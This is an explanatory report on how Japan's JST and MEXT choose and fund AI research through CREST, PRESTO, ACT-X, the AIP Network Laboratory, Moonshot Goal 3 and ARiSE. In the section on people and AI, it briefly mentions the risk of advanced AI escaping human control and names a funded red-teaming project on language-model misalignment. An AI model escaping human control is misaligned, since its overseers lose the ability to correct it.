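# How the Japan Science and Technology Agency organizes its funding of AI research

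## How a government objective becomes a JST research grant

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) is a public body that funds scientific research, mostly at universities and institutes it does not run. It belongs to the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) and supports many fields, including artificial intelligence, materials, quantum physics and the life sciences. For JST's best-known grants, the ministry first picks a broad topic, and researchers then compete for money to work on it.

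JST dates its founding to October 1996, when the government merged a scientific information centre with an older development corporation to form the Japan Science and Technology Corporation. According to JST's anniversary volume, *Supporting Science and Technology in Japan*, the corporation became the present agency, an independent administrative institution, in October 2003 and a "national research and development agency" in April 2015. The minister sets multi-year goals for agencies of this kind, and each agency manages its own operations within them.

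JST's standing grants for basic research, including AI, are called the Strategic Basic Research Programs. CREST funds teams, PRESTO funds individual researchers, ACT-X funds individuals early in their careers, and ERATO funds a large project under one leader. JST calls each group of grant-holders a "virtual research institute". The grant-holders stay in their own laboratories, but for a few years they share a theme, a head and regular meetings.

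### From evidence to a grant

MEXT's current way of choosing topics dates back to a 2014 review of the programmes by a panel of outside experts. The panel's report, *Expert Panel Report on the Envisioned State of Strategic Basic Research* (MEXT, 2014), proposed starting with the research literature. JST would search a database of Japanese papers and grant reports for rising and falling themes, and MEXT would consult the Science Map, on which a government institute plots clusters of the most-cited 1% of papers worldwide. Because papers lag behind the research, MEXT would then ask researchers and expert bodies which of these trends were likely to matter. Next, scientists, industry people and experts on public needs would hold workshops to imagine society 20 and 30 years ahead and work back to the research it would require. MEXT would use all of this to choose the topics.

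A MEXT advisory council set out formal guidelines for choosing strategic objectives in MEXT's *戦略目標等策定指針* (June 2015). The guidelines include trends in papers, interviews with experts, and a judgement of scientific value and of social and economic impact. The notice of new topics ten years later, MEXT's *令和７年度 戦略目標・研究開発目標について* (2025), describes the same elements.

MEXT gives JST a strategic objective, a statement of what the research should achieve and why the country wants it. JST turns the objective into one or more research areas, each a time-limited theme with its own call for proposals. For CREST, PRESTO and ACT-X, JST's program directors evaluate every proposed area and its head before the area opens, according to JST's *令和6年度戦略的創造研究推進事業における新規発足研究領域及び研究総括の設定について*, which covers an earlier round. There were six directors in April 2025, according to JST's *About our programs*. They included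 a university president, a freelance journalist and Jun-ichi Tsujii, a fellow at the AI research centre of AIST, the industry ministry's research institute.

The table shows who decides at each stage. The dates are for fiscal year (FY) 2025 and come from JST's advance notice (JST, 2025) and its April announcement, *戦略的創造研究推進事業における２０２５年度新規研究領域と研究総括の決定および研究提案の募集について* (2025).

| Step | Who decides | FY2025 round |
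|---|---|---|
| Strategic objectives | MEXT | Six, in February 2025 |
| Research areas and their supervisors | JST, through its program directors | Ten new areas, on 8 April |
| Call for proposals | JST, on terms set by each supervisor | 8 April to early June |
| Selection | The supervisor, with advisers | June to mid-August |
| Start of research | JST | 1 October |

JST appoints a research supervisor, usually a senior professor, to run each area and choose its projects. About ten advisers from universities and companies help, but the choice rests on the supervisor's own judgement, according to JST's 2025–26 brochure, *Strategic Basic Research Programs*. In CREST the supervisor also decides how many projects to take (usually 10 to 20), the size of each budget, and whether to add stage gates, which are checkpoints that a project must pass to continue. In both CREST and PRESTO the supervisor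 can later redirect a project, speed it up or stop it. An area normally takes applications in three successive years, so the supervisor can fill gaps in the second and third.

Midway and at the end, the advisers assess the projects, and JST assesses whole areas by their contribution to the objective, their results and their wider effects. The 2014 panel wanted MEXT to examine the objectives every year as well, and to revise its guidelines when an objective turned out badly. JST publishes the winning projects with the supervisor's comments on the round, as in its *2025年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（CREST） 新規採択課題・総括総評*.

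### What CRDS contributes

JST has some influence on the ministry's choice as well as carrying it out. It houses a think tank, the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), founded in 2003, which surveys research fields, compares Japan with other countries and writes proposals for policymakers. The 2014 panel named CRDS among the bodies that MEXT should consult when it narrows its list of trends. Toshiki Nagano, a senior CRDS fellow who spoke on the centre's latest AI report in Nagano (2026), *AI for Science時代の科学技術・イノベーション戦略*, has also been a technical adviser to MEXT since 2015.

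One CRDS proposal on AI and robots clearly corresponds to one of the objectives. In February 2022 CRDS held a workshop on robots that can cope with unplanned situations and wrote it up in *現実空間を認識し、臨機応変に対応できるロボットの実現に向けて* (2022). That August it published the proposal, *リアルワールド・ロボティクス* (2022), with the English title "Real-World Robotics". CRDS argued that factory robots repeat fixed movements in a closed space and fail in homes or disaster sites, where sensors miss things and conditions keep changing. It found that Japan gave generous support to robots close to market but little to the basic research. It recommended work on "adaptive intelligence" and "adaptive body" together, and called for a programme to start soon, giving JST's Strategic Basic Research Programs as an example.

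In February 2025 MEXT set an objective on intelligent systems that respond flexibly to real environments. Its wording and its pairing of mind and body are close to CRDS's. But the objective's English summary, *Research and Development in intelligent systems that flexibly responds to real-world environments*, does not mention CRDS, so the link is an inference from content and timing.

An older proposal and objective form a similar pair. The subtitle of CRDS's proposal on "Wisdom Computing", JST CRDS's *知のコンピューティング* (2014), includes "creative collaboration between humans and machines", and the name of the FY2014 objective, JST's *人間と機械の創造的協働を実現する知的情報処理技術の開発* (2014), contains nearly the same phrase. CRDS published the proposal in May 2014, after that fiscal year had begun, so the think tank and the ministry were probably working alongside each other.

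In November 2026, the government set up an Institute for Critical and Emerging Technology Strategy to analyse AI, quantum and other advanced technologies for science policy and economic security. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Establishes Think Tank on Advanced Tech* (2026), it starts with a staff of ten under the chairman of the machinery maker Komatsu, and the minister for science and technology policy called it "a core think tank". Its subjects will overlap with those of CRDS. But the announcement contained nothing about CRDS, and ten people could hardly take over its surveys, so CRDS's part in setting objectives looks unchanged for now.

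### One objective followed to a laboratory

In *実環境に柔軟に対応できる知能システムに関する研究開発* (2025), MEXT justified the 2025 objective by arguing that AI runs on phones and other devices and cannot act physically by itself, while services, manufacturing and transport are expected to run short of workers. The ministry set three goals: intelligent systems that adapt to real surroundings, closer integration of intelligence with bodies and motors, and communication networks suited to such machines.

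JST opened two areas under the objective. The CREST area, for teams, is called "Fundamentals and Core Technologies for Embodied AI" in English and is led by Tetsuya Ogata, a roboticist at Waseda University. JST's description asks for theory and core technology that let AI respond "flexibly and safely" to unpredictable changes, and lists eight advisers, including one from the research arm of the telecoms company KDDI. The PRESTO area, for individuals, is called "Fundamental Innovation for Real-World Intelligent Systems" and is led by Tatsuya Harada of the University of Tokyo. It is more ambitious, seeking systems that perform varied tasks in real environments "at or beyond human capabilities". In both areas, JST broadened the ministry's third goal from networks to the system infrastructure that AI needs, a small example of the latitude it has once it receives an objective.

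RAISE ("Real-World Adaptive Intelligence from Soft Embodiment"), led by Koh Hosoda of Kyoto University, is one of the CREST projects that began in October 2025, with a grant running from FY2025 to FY2030. Hosoda (2025) writes in *About Us* that robots can now learn by imitation or in simulation without anyone programming each movement, but that this takes a great deal of computing, electricity and data, while animals manage with small brains and little energy. Hosoda attributes the animals' efficiency partly to "morphological computation", in which a soft body's physical response replaces some of the calculation a controller would otherwise do. For example, a soft fingertip moulds itself to a cup without anyone working out each point of contact. The project combines soft bodies with AI so that a robot can keep learning in the place where it works.

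The 2022 CRDS proposal listed soft robotics as one topic under the adaptive body, but neither MEXT's summary of its objective nor JST's description of the CREST area mentions it. Hosoda proposed a soft body in response to the government's broader request for AI with a body.

### KAKENHI, and the argument over ministry-set topics

Most Japanese researchers are more familiar with KAKENHI, the Grants-in-Aid for Scientific Research, which has no strategic objectives. Researchers in any field propose whatever they like, and specialists in that field judge the proposals. About 27 per cent of some 100,000 applications succeed, according to MEXT's *科学研究費助成事業（科研費）*. KAKENHI had 247.9 billion yen in the initial FY2026 budget, against an estimated 44.1 billion for JST's Strategic Basic Research Programs in all fields. An AI researcher whose idea fits no current JST objective can still apply to KAKENHI,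 which makes the dispute about the smaller JST programs much less heated.

The 2014 panel argued that the state should set research topics. New knowledge benefits everyone, as policing and fire services do, so markets will pay for too little of it, and when the state pays for research with some use in view, it needs a way to connect researchers' curiosity to public purposes. The panel conceded that the more specific the expected economic value, the weaker the claim on public money. MEXT also cites results, reporting in its budget request for the programmes, *戦略的創造研究推進事業(新技術シーズ創出)*, that about 15 per cent of their papers rank among the most-cited tenth, compared with 10 per cent for Japan as a whole. This is weak evidence for ministry-set topics, because supervisors pick strong researchers, who would probably be well cited on KAKENHI money too.

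Some of the strongest evidence against this approach comes from people JST had funded or hired. In the agency's anniversary volume, Isamu Akasaki, who shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physics for the blue light-emitting diode, recalled that most researchers and money stayed with zinc selenide in the early 1990s, although his gallium nitride devices already worked. MEXT now begins with a survey of the literature, which at that time would probably have pointed to zinc selenide. The example also counts in JST's favour, because its predecessor had backed gallium nitride since 1986, through a different programme.

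In the same volume, the chemist Ei-ichi Negishi described how, after winning the 2010 Nobel Prize, he gave Prime Minister Naoto Kan a list of research topics. A year or two later, JST had a programme on one of them, with Negishi in a leading role. Negishi presented this as a success, but it also illustrates why the 2014 panel asked for a more transparent procedure.

The panel cited a survey of scientists in which a fair number of highly cited papers came from work that had strayed from its plan, and it warned MEXT against objectives so narrow that they would stifle research. A council review took this further five years later. Its draft, MEXT's *戦略的創造研究推進事業（新技術シーズ創出）の充実・強化に向けて* (2019), has headings on broader objectives, better-made objectives and more support for young researchers. The FY2026 list in JST (2026) includes objectives as broad as "digital space-time expansion" and "augmented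 senses and cognition". Objectives this broad address the concern about narrowness, but they move the real choice of research from the ministry to the supervisor.

Breadth does not make the process faster, and for AI slowness may be the more serious problem. More than three and a half years passed between the CRDS workshop on adaptable robots and the first grants in October 2025. Ogata (2026) told applicants in *実環境知能システムを実現する基礎理論と基盤技術の創出* that, meanwhile, training walking robots by trial and error had gone from a research result to a general technique reproduced by groups around the world, especially Chinese companies. The main remedy within the system is the supervisor's power to change course. Ogata issued a policy for JST's 2026 call of the same title, under the same objective.

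### Two kinds of money and one calendar

JST funds the Strategic Basic Research Programs from its operating grant, a yearly block of money that it divides among its activities. CREST and PRESTO therefore have no separate appropriation. MEXT publishes a figure for the programs as a whole, the 44.1 billion yen given above for FY2026, but labels it an estimate within the operating grant.

The other kind of money is a fund that JST can spend over several years. The government usually creates or tops up such funds through a supplementary budget, which is extra spending approved partway through the fiscal year. ARiSE, the programme opened in 2026 for AI in scientific research, got its first 32 billion yen from the FY2025 supplementary budget. MEXT is converting the remaining parts of KAKENHI to funds so that researchers can spend as the work requires and do less paperwork. The drawback is that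 one supplementary budget creates no expectation of another. A one-off sum meant to last several years also looks misleadingly large beside an annual budget.

For the ordinary budget, ministries submit requests in August, the cabinet usually approves a draft in late December, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, votes on it before or soon after the fiscal year begins in April. JST announces its spring calls for proposals before that vote, and its 2025 and 2026 notices made the calls conditional on the budget passing.

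As of early December 2026, the figures for FY2027 are only requests. MEXT has requested 48.4 billion yen for the Strategic Basic Research Programs, about 10 per cent more than this year's estimate. It has also requested 455.2 billion yen for KAKENHI, an increase of more than 80 per cent, including 204.2 billion under a special investment heading called "strong and prosperous Japan". If the cabinet approved both requests, the funding gap between researcher-chosen and ministry-chosen topics would widen considerably.

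JST's current medium- to long-term plan, its fifth, ends in March 2027. MEXT normally sets the goals for the next period in the last months of the old one, so those goals and JST's FY2027 budget will probably be decided in the same winter.

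## What CREST, PRESTO, ACT-X and ERATO fund in AI

The four programmes differ in grant length, grant size and who can apply. The table gives the terms that MEXT published with its FY2027 budget request. The sums are for the whole project and exclude overheads.

| Programme | Who receives the grant | Length | Research money | Began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | A team under one principal investigator | 5.5 years | 150–500 million yen | 1995 |
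| PRESTO | An individual | 3.5 years | 30–40 million yen | 1991 |
| ACT-X | An individual less than eight years past a doctorate | 2.5 years | 5–15 million yen | 2019 |
| ERATO | One leader, who directs several research groups | About 5 years | About 1.2 billion yen | 1981 |

(For CREST, PRESTO and ERATO the last column gives the start of a predecessor. They took their present form in 2002.)

The sizes suggest that a researcher would start with ACT-X soon after a doctorate, use PRESTO to build up an independent line of work, and then move to CREST with a team. MEXT's best example is the immunologist Shimon Sakaguchi of Osaka University, who had support from both PRESTO and CREST and won a Nobel Prize in 2025 for discovering regulatory T cells. Among AI researchers, the move from receiving grants to awarding them is better documented than the move from one program to the next. Ichiro Takeuchi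 of Nagoya University won a CREST grant in 2021 and became supervisor of a PRESTO area on AI and robots in research in 2024.

Moving from PRESTO to CREST is a big step, since a CREST team grant can be ten times as large as a PRESTO grant. MEXT has asked for more projects in both programmes for FY2027, and for more help for PRESTO researchers who want to form teams.

### The AIP Network Laboratory

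JST has managed its AI-related areas jointly since 2016 as the AIP Network Laboratory. The laboratory has a head but no premises, and each area keeps its own supervisor and advisers. Joint management mostly adds things that would be hard to organise within a single area.

The AIP Network Laboratory runs the AIP Challenge Program, which supports young members of CREST teams. JST (2022) told applicants that they could propose their own topic if it also helped the team's project, and that those selected would present their results to supervisors and advisers from other areas. The laboratory also works with foreign partners. JST lists nine AI projects that it chose with the German and French funding agencies in 2020, and a series of workshops with a European informatics consortium. A newer call for joint Japanese and American research on information and communication covers April 2026 to March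 2029, according to JST's *AIPネットワークラボ 日米情報通信研究 日本側応募申請書*.

Day-to-day contact between areas appears more limited. The CREST area on trustworthy AI held twelve seminars between 2021 and 2024 and opened them to PRESTO researchers working under the same objective. Attendance ranged from 17 to 65, but no seminar drew more than seven people from PRESTO, according to the supervisor's own account in JST's *研究領域「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025).

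In April 2026 the laboratory had 339 projects in 17 areas, according to the list in MEXT's *Science for AI／Science of AI の推進について* (2026).

| Programme | Area (shortened) | Supervisor | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | Data and AI in the life sciences | Okada | 17 |
| CREST | System software | Okabe | 13 |
| CREST | Mathematics for prediction and control | Kotani | 11 |
| CREST | Trustworthy AI systems | Aizawa | 7 |
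| CREST | People and AI: interdisciplinary systems | Izumi | 6 |
| CREST | Embodied AI | Ogata | 5 |
| CREST | Mathematics for using information | Ueda | 5 |
| PRESTO | Human-centred interaction | Kuzuoka | 36 |
| PRESTO | New science through mathematics | Arai | 27 |
| PRESTO | Technology for social change | Kurihara | 23 |
| PRESTO | AI and robots in research | Takeuchi | 21 |
| PRESTO | Information and communication technology | Higashino | 9 |
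| PRESTO | People and AI: component technologies | Yamashita | 9 |
| PRESTO | Real-world intelligent systems | Harada | 9 |
| ACT-X | Next-generation AI and mathematics | Hara | 72 |
| ACT-X | Life and information | Sugita | 38 |
| ACT-X | Cyberinfrastructure | Shimojo | 31 |

Individuals hold four-fifths of these projects, but teams probably get most of the money. The average CREST team in trustworthy AI receives about 311 million yen. At that rate, the 64 CREST projects would cost roughly 20 billion yen over their full terms, compared with at most 5.4 billion for the PRESTO projects and about 2 billion for ACT-X.

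MEXT puts the laboratory's budget at 9.44 billion yen in FY2026, up from 8.44 billion in FY2025, although the number of areas fell from 19 to 17. Both sums are estimated portions of JST's operating grant. The FY2026 figure is about 21 per cent of the 44.1 billion yen for the Strategic Basic Research Programs in all fields. The laboratory's budget is only a rough guide to AI spending, because the laboratory also covers much mathematics and biology, and researchers elsewhere in the programmes use AI too. MEXT's FY2027 request for the programmes gives no separate figure for the AI areas.

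No ERATO project appears on the laboratory's lists for FY2025 or FY2026, so the 9.44 billion presumably includes nothing for ERATO. ERATO could still support AI research outside the laboratory, for example under a project leader in neuroscience who does a lot of AI work.

### Trustworthy AI

MEXT set an objective called "Trusted AI" for FY2020. Its three parts were new methods that overcome the weaknesses of current AI, ways to assure the reliability and safety of whole systems, and tools that help people check data and make their own decisions. JST opened a CREST area under Akiko Aizawa of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and a PRESTO area under Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University.

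Aizawa's area received 128 applications over three years and accepted 12, or 9 per cent. Each project runs for 5.5 years, between October 2020 and March 2028, and together they will cost 3.7 billion yen. Seven were still running in April 2026.

Takeuchi's team in this area studies how to test whether a pattern that a neural network picks out is real or just noise. Suppose a network highlights part of a brain scan as abnormal, and a doctor then tests whether that part differs from the rest. An ordinary significance test will exaggerate the difference, because the network chose the region for looking different. The team uses selective inference, which accounts for this by calculating the probability of a chance result given that the network chose that region. It has automated the calculation for several kinds of deep-learning model, including transformers, the design behind today's language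 models. According to JST, no other test for deep learning has a mathematical guarantee that holds for samples of limited size. The guarantee covers only chance findings, so a region can differ reliably from its surroundings and still have nothing to do with disease.

Takayuki Ito's team at Kyoto University built software agents that moderate online discussions. The team tested them in four trials in Indonesia and Afghanistan, with 20 to 200 participants. In questionnaires, ethnic bias and anxiety between groups fell when an agent moderated the discussion and rose when none did. These are self-reported attitudes from fairly small groups, so the result is suggestive at best. But the system has also had real use. When American troops left Kabul in August 2021, the team kept it running, hid users' names and sent the United Nations settlements agency what Afghans wrote.

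The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made several of the plans outdated. Kentaro Inui's team at Tohoku University had set out to build systems that explain their judgements in words. It added a study of how language models store facts and whether the reasoning they give when prompted matches their internal processing. Aizawa had reserved only 16 million yen for such changes, and obtained another 111 million over four years by applying to CREST's regular budget reviews.

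Aizawa had required every applicant to define "trust", and the definitions varied widely. One team working on distributed machine learning counted low energy use as part of it. In November 2023 the area's advisers complained that some projects had still not made clear what they meant by the term. A fellow of CRDS, JST's think tank, helped by distinguishing trustworthiness, a quality of the AI that evidence can support, from trust, a person's attitude, which may have no evidence behind it. Seiji Yamada's team at NII works on the gap between the two. Its software is meant to detect when a doctor relies on an AI too much or too little and cue the doctor to correct this. The team has a prototype for reading chest X-rays.

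PRESTO's work under the same objective was more theoretical. Arimura's area had 30 researchers in October 2023, according to JST's *Technology, Application and Research Areas*. The area is no longer on the laboratory's list for FY2026. Its first 11 grants went to researchers in fields from robot control to music, and JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIの基盤技術」事後評価（課題評価）結果* (2023) describes their results.

Masaaki Nishino of the telecoms company NTT studied machine learning with a "verifier", a separate program that checks a model's output against written rules. For example, a verifier might block a dangerous command from an automatic pilot. Nishino examined whether such interference makes the model less accurate overall. He proved that, whatever the rules, a verifier does not raise the upper limit on the model's error with new data. If the model already predicts well enough, adding the verifier only when the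 model is used does not harm its performance either. A verifier cannot catch mistakes that its rules don't cover.

Ayumi Igarashi of the University of Tokyo worked on the fair division of things that can't be split, such as chores or medical supplies. For preferences with a certain mathematical structure, Igarashi devised a method that is efficient, approximately fair and gives people no reason to lie about what they want. These properties had been hard to combine in earlier theory. Igarashi also worked with a non-profit on an app for dividing housework, and the app's website had more than 10,000 visits by July 2022. This work is closer to economics than to AI, which shows how broadly the area's objective was interpreted.

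### People and AI together, and how much of this is safety research

The successor to "Trusted AI" is an objective on a safe and comfortable society in which people and AI live and work together. Kiyoshi Izumi of the University of Tokyo leads its CREST area, and Naomi Yamashita of Kyoto University leads its PRESTO area. Both areas are based on the assumption that many different AI systems will interact with people and with one another, and both include the social sciences. One of Izumi's six teams, led by the linguist Daisuke Bekki of Ochanomizu University, studies how people and language models can learn from each other's feedback. The project runs from October 2025 to March 2031, according to JST's *The Nexus of Human-LLM Interaction*.

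The call for Izumi's area, JST (2025), mentions the risk that advanced AI systems will behave unexpectedly or escape human control. In April 2026, Yamashita similarly warned applicants about AI agents that interact on their own, and asked for ways to spot the social problems of AI before they occur. But the tasks in Izumi's call are broader, covering safe coexistence, cooperation among AI systems, and methods for evaluating groups of people and AI.

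Most of this is safety research in the ordinary engineering sense, which aims to make systems more reliable, explainable and fair. Little of it addresses the central concern of the AI safety field, which is how to keep a very capable system from pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Inui's work on the internal workings of language models and Nishino's verifiers are the most relevant to that concern, because both could help people check or limit such a system.

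JST also funds work on misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people want) through its K Program, which develops technologies that matter for economic security. In the funded project, *Red Teaming Framework for Misalignment of Large Language Models*, misalignment means faults such as false information, discriminatory text, licence violations and leaks of personal data. These are mostly problems of bad output rather than loss of control.

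### CRONOS

CRONOS, a programme for information and communication research that began in FY2024, also funds work on testing AI. It belongs to the same family of programmes, but MEXT budgets for it separately. Its budget rose from 1.3 billion yen in FY2025 to 2.0 billion in FY2026, and the request for FY2027 is 3.5 billion.

CRONOS funds research towards "grand challenges", which are based on workshops and suggestions from researchers. A basic project gets about 40 million yen a year for six fiscal years. Projects can then compete for about 25 million yen more a year, for up to three years, to try out their results in software or on real data. Problems found in the trials are supposed to go back to the basic researchers. The FY2026 budget covers 26 continuing projects and 14 new ones.

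MEXT's chart of the fields CRONOS covers includes AI evaluation and auditing, benchmarks, uncertainty estimation, autonomous agents, wireless communication and cybersecurity. Evaluation and auditing are closer to current safety work than most of the research sought in the AIP areas. The chart shows what researchers may propose, but does not break down the 40 projects by field.

### How good is the evidence of success?

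JST's midterm review of Aizawa's area, *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書*, rated it "excellent". The review counted 530 international papers, 128 awards and six patent applications, as well as 47 AIP Challenge awards to the area's young researchers from 2021 to 2024. It also criticized teams for not working together enough, and a few for still assuming that people will automatically trust a better AI.

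The paper count is less impressive than it looks. An earlier CREST area on AI also produced more than 500 papers. JST's review of that area, *CREST｢イノベーション創発に資する人工知能基盤技術の創出と統合化｣研究領域中間評価報告書*, called the number of papers an unsuitable measure for an area meant to put AI to use. Adoption is a better measure of such work. For example, Isao Echizen's team at NII has licensed its detector of fake face videos to several Japanese companies.

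PRESTO's project reviews are weaker evidence. Arimura and 15 advisers assessed the first 11 projects in December 2023, with no outside evaluator. All 11 reviews are favorable, which is unsurprising because the reviewers had coached the researchers for three years. One of the advisers, Hisashi Kashima of Kyoto University, also led a CREST team under the same objective. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they make outside evaluation more valuable.

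MEXT's citation figure, which places 15 per cent of papers among the most-cited tenth, covers every field, and MEXT does not give one for AI. MEXT reports a higher share, about 17 per cent, for a programme that supports elite research centres but pays none of their project costs. This suggests that picking strong researchers explains a good part of the lead over the national average.

A fairer test would follow the same people over time. MEXT already does this for a fellowship that sends young researchers abroad. It tracked 147 fellows and found that their share of highly cited papers rose during the fellowship. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a grant would be better still. Aizawa's area interviewed 31 teams and turned down 19, which is too few to prove much, but the same comparison across all the CREST areas would show whether the grants themselves make a difference.

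## Moonshot, ARiSE and RISTEX

JST also funds AI research outside MEXT's yearly strategic objectives, through three programs that get their topics in different ways. Moonshot pursues goals set by the government, most of them for 2050. ARiSE funds the use of AI in scientific research, and RISTEX studies social problems, including those that new technology creates.

| Programme | Who sets the goal | Who manages | Source of money | What ends a project |
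|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | The Cabinet Office's science council | A program director for each goal, whom JST appoints | A fund, mainly from supplementary budgets | The director's decision, the council's five-year review or the ten-year limit |
| ARiSE | MEXT | JST, through a program director and program officers | A fund, from the FY2025 supplementary budget | The end of its term, normally three years |
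| RISTEX | JST, within areas that MEXT budgets for | JST, with advisers | JST's operating grant | The end of its term |

### Moonshot

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a Cabinet Office body chaired by the prime minister, launched Moonshot in December 2018. The council was only partly satisfied with an earlier programme, ImPACT, which had given research managers wide freedom to take risks. According to CSTI's *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018), some ImPACT work was not daring or original enough, and too few foreign researchers took part. Under Moonshot, the government would choose goals ambitious enough to attract leading researchers, who would pursue them "without fear of failure".

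By early 2020, the government had narrowed 25 examples of possible research to six goals, the news site Keguan Japan (2020) reported. There are now ten, and JST shares them with three other agencies. For JST's goals, MEXT first decides which fields the research should cover. JST then appoints a program director, who helps it recruit project managers and assembles a portfolio of different approaches. The operating rules for the health goal, for example, allow a portfolio to include both risky projects with large potential benefits and safer projects with smaller ones. The director can move money towards projects that are making progress and stop those unlikely to produce results.

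CSTI reviews each goal in its fifth year and decides whether to continue it. Support lasts at most ten years, so funding for the first goals ends around 2030, two decades before their deadline. Companies would have to pay for much of the work after that.

MEXT set up JST's Moonshot fund with 80 billion yen from the FY2018 supplementary budget, then added 68 billion from the FY2021 supplementary budget and 152.2 billion from the FY2023 one. The total, about 300 billion yen, funds research in many fields, including quantum computers and fusion energy. The initial FY2026 budget added only 1.6 billion. For FY2027, MEXT has requested 57.7 billion, including 56.1 billion under the "strong and prosperous Japan" heading.

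The government lists two of the ten Moonshot goals under AI and advanced robotics. Goal 1 is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time, partly through remotely controlled robots and avatars. Goal 3 is more directly about AI. It is to develop robots that learn and act by themselves and live alongside people by 2050.

### Goal 3 and its five-year review

Mitsuru Ishizuka, an adviser to Goal 3, explained the choice of topic in *Moonshot目標3（AIロボット）のAI* (2021). He wrote that Japan was behind the United States and China in AI and would struggle to compete, especially in purely online AI, so it made sense to combine AI with robotics, where Japan was strong.

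The goal began with four projects: a personal robot that would stay with its owner for life, construction machines that work as a group, a robot scientist, and robots that adapt to the people they help. Kanako Harada of the University of Tokyo led the robot scientist project, whose website lists mathematicians, roboticists and plant biologists among its members. Ichiro Takeuchi, whose CREST team tests whether the patterns that neural networks find are real, worked on active learning, in which an AI chooses what data to collect next.

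In April 2025 Toshio Fukuda, then the program director, reported to CSTI that humanoid robots trained with AI were advancing remarkably fast (Fukuda, 2025, *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*). CSTI evaluated Goal 3 that November and, according to the draft evaluation (CSTI, 2025), found that the projects were making steady progress. A prototype humanoid could do housework and help with nursing under set conditions, and robots had practised installing solar panels on a mock lunar surface. The robot scientist had found promising substances for making plants hardier, and had done so more efficiently than conventional methods would.

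But CSTI also concluded that the situation had changed greatly since 2020, with American and Chinese developers connecting generative AI to humanoid robots and testing them in factories and warehouses. It kept the goal and its 2050 targets but replaced all three 2030 targets. One of the old targets was a robot that at least 90 per cent of people would feel comfortable working with under set rules. The main new target is a prototype general-purpose humanoid that can complete a series of tasks at a particular workplace, with human help, and that private investors might back. CSTI wanted a human shape because people design tools and buildings for human bodies.

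CSTI attached nine conditions. Among other things, it asked for:

- a plan to renew the programme, possibly by recruiting its projects again
- benchmarks for comparing the technology with foreign work
- specific technical levels to reach in the eighth and tenth years
- a handover to younger researchers
- a plan for getting the robots into use, including private money.

Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo took over as director, and JST held a new competition. Of the 53 people who applied, 14 won (Kuniyoshi 2026, a report with the same title as Fukuda's). Three projects to build and test complete humanoids get 3 billion yen each over five years, and four specialised ones get 1 billion each. Seven small projects on components get 100 million each over three years, with a possible two-year extension. The awards total about 13.7 billion yen.

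The three largest projects have concrete tasks for 2030. Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda University wants a robot to change an incontinence pad, which involves turning, wiping and dressing a person. Kento Kawaharazuka of the University of Tokyo is working on a robot that can help people move house and pass on its skills to other robots and people. Kensuke Harada of Osaka University wants a humanoid to attach loads to cranes on building sites. Among the small projects, Kenjiro Tadakuma, also of Osaka, is designing a hand and arm that are mechanically unlikely to exert dangerous force even if the controller malfunctions, which is a useful safeguard for a robot that learns by trial and error.

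The competition brought in younger leaders, and more than half of the 14 are under 50. The subject changed less. Ogata's project, for example, has the same name as the original personal robot project. Grant-makers and recipients also have close ties. Ogata runs JST's CREST area on embodied AI, and Kawaharazuka works at the university centre that Kuniyoshi directs. Kuniyoshi presents Ogata's double role as a way to coordinate the programmes, which it probably is, but it also gives a few people a lot of influence over Japanese robotics.

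The government's Moonshot strategy council approved Goal 3's response to the conditions on 14 July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report (2026). CSTI's draft had asked for this by the end of March, and the other three goals under review met that deadline. Goal 3 was presumably late because it had to choose its projects first.

Under Kuniyoshi's plan, Goal 3 will try to make robots that learn on the spot from little data, using touch as well as sight. He contrasts this with the approach of foreign developers. He says American developers train robots largely in simulation, while Chinese developers collect huge amounts of data by operating robots remotely. By 2028, the Goal 3 robots should manage at least one task that no earlier robot could do, and by 2030 at least two kinds of workplace task despite missing parts or rearranged surroundings. Kuniyoshi has asked for extra money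 for more prototypes, more AI researchers and new themes, such as robots that can act sensibly when they lose their network connection. In its FY2027 request for Moonshot, MEXT mentions Goal 3 as one of the goals to expand.

### Can anyone be held to a goal for 2050?

In *STI政策に関する「我が国の基本的課題のレビュー」(13)* (2025), Ryo Hirasawa of the Institute for Future Engineering argues that politicians choose Japan's large science projects without proper deliberation, and that the state then manages them loosely and assesses their results as a formality. The criticism covers large projects in general, for example those that cost 3 billion yen or more. Moonshot's 2050 deadline makes these problems worse, because the people who chose a goal will have moved on by the time anyone can tell whether it has succeeded.

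CSTI justifies distant goals by arguing that problems such as an ageing population need research that goes beyond extending existing technology. The directors' power to stop projects and the five-year review are meant to keep that research under control. The director also judges each finished project with help from advisers, according to JST's *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（事後評価）について（目標３）*. JST's *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）* explains that outside specialists give a JST governing committee their views on the programme as a whole.

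Goal 3 provides evidence for both sides. The review was far more than a formality, since it led to a new director, new projects and new targets. But CSTI dropped the old 2030 targets about four years early, so probably no one will check whether the researchers would have met them. The new target is also closer to what American and Chinese companies are already doing, which fits poorly with the original demand for ideas beyond existing technology.

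CSTI continued all four of the goals it reviewed in November 2025. Goals 8 and 9, on extreme weather and mental well-being, are due for review in FY2026. MEXT has already requested larger FY2027 budgets for both, so it evidently expects them to continue.

### MEXT's AI for Science policy

ARiSE has a much shorter horizon. It comes from a policy that MEXT adopted on 31 March 2026 to promote "AI for Science", the use of AI at every stage of research, from reading the literature to running experiments. MEXT listed 20 actions for FY2026 to FY2030, along with these targets:

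| Target | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Third place in the world for AI-related papers among the most-cited tenth | FY2035 |
| 3,000 examples of AI in use in research | Within three years |
| 3,000 more people with advanced skills in using AI for research | Within five years |
| At least three automated laboratories open to researchers across Japan | Within five years |
| At least ten times as much shared computing power for AI in science | FY2030 |

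MEXT also wants Japan to rise from tenth to fifth in the world in the share of its papers that relate to AI. This is the weakest of the targets, because researchers could help meet it by adding AI to work that doesn't need it. The computing target is easier to check and more clearly useful.

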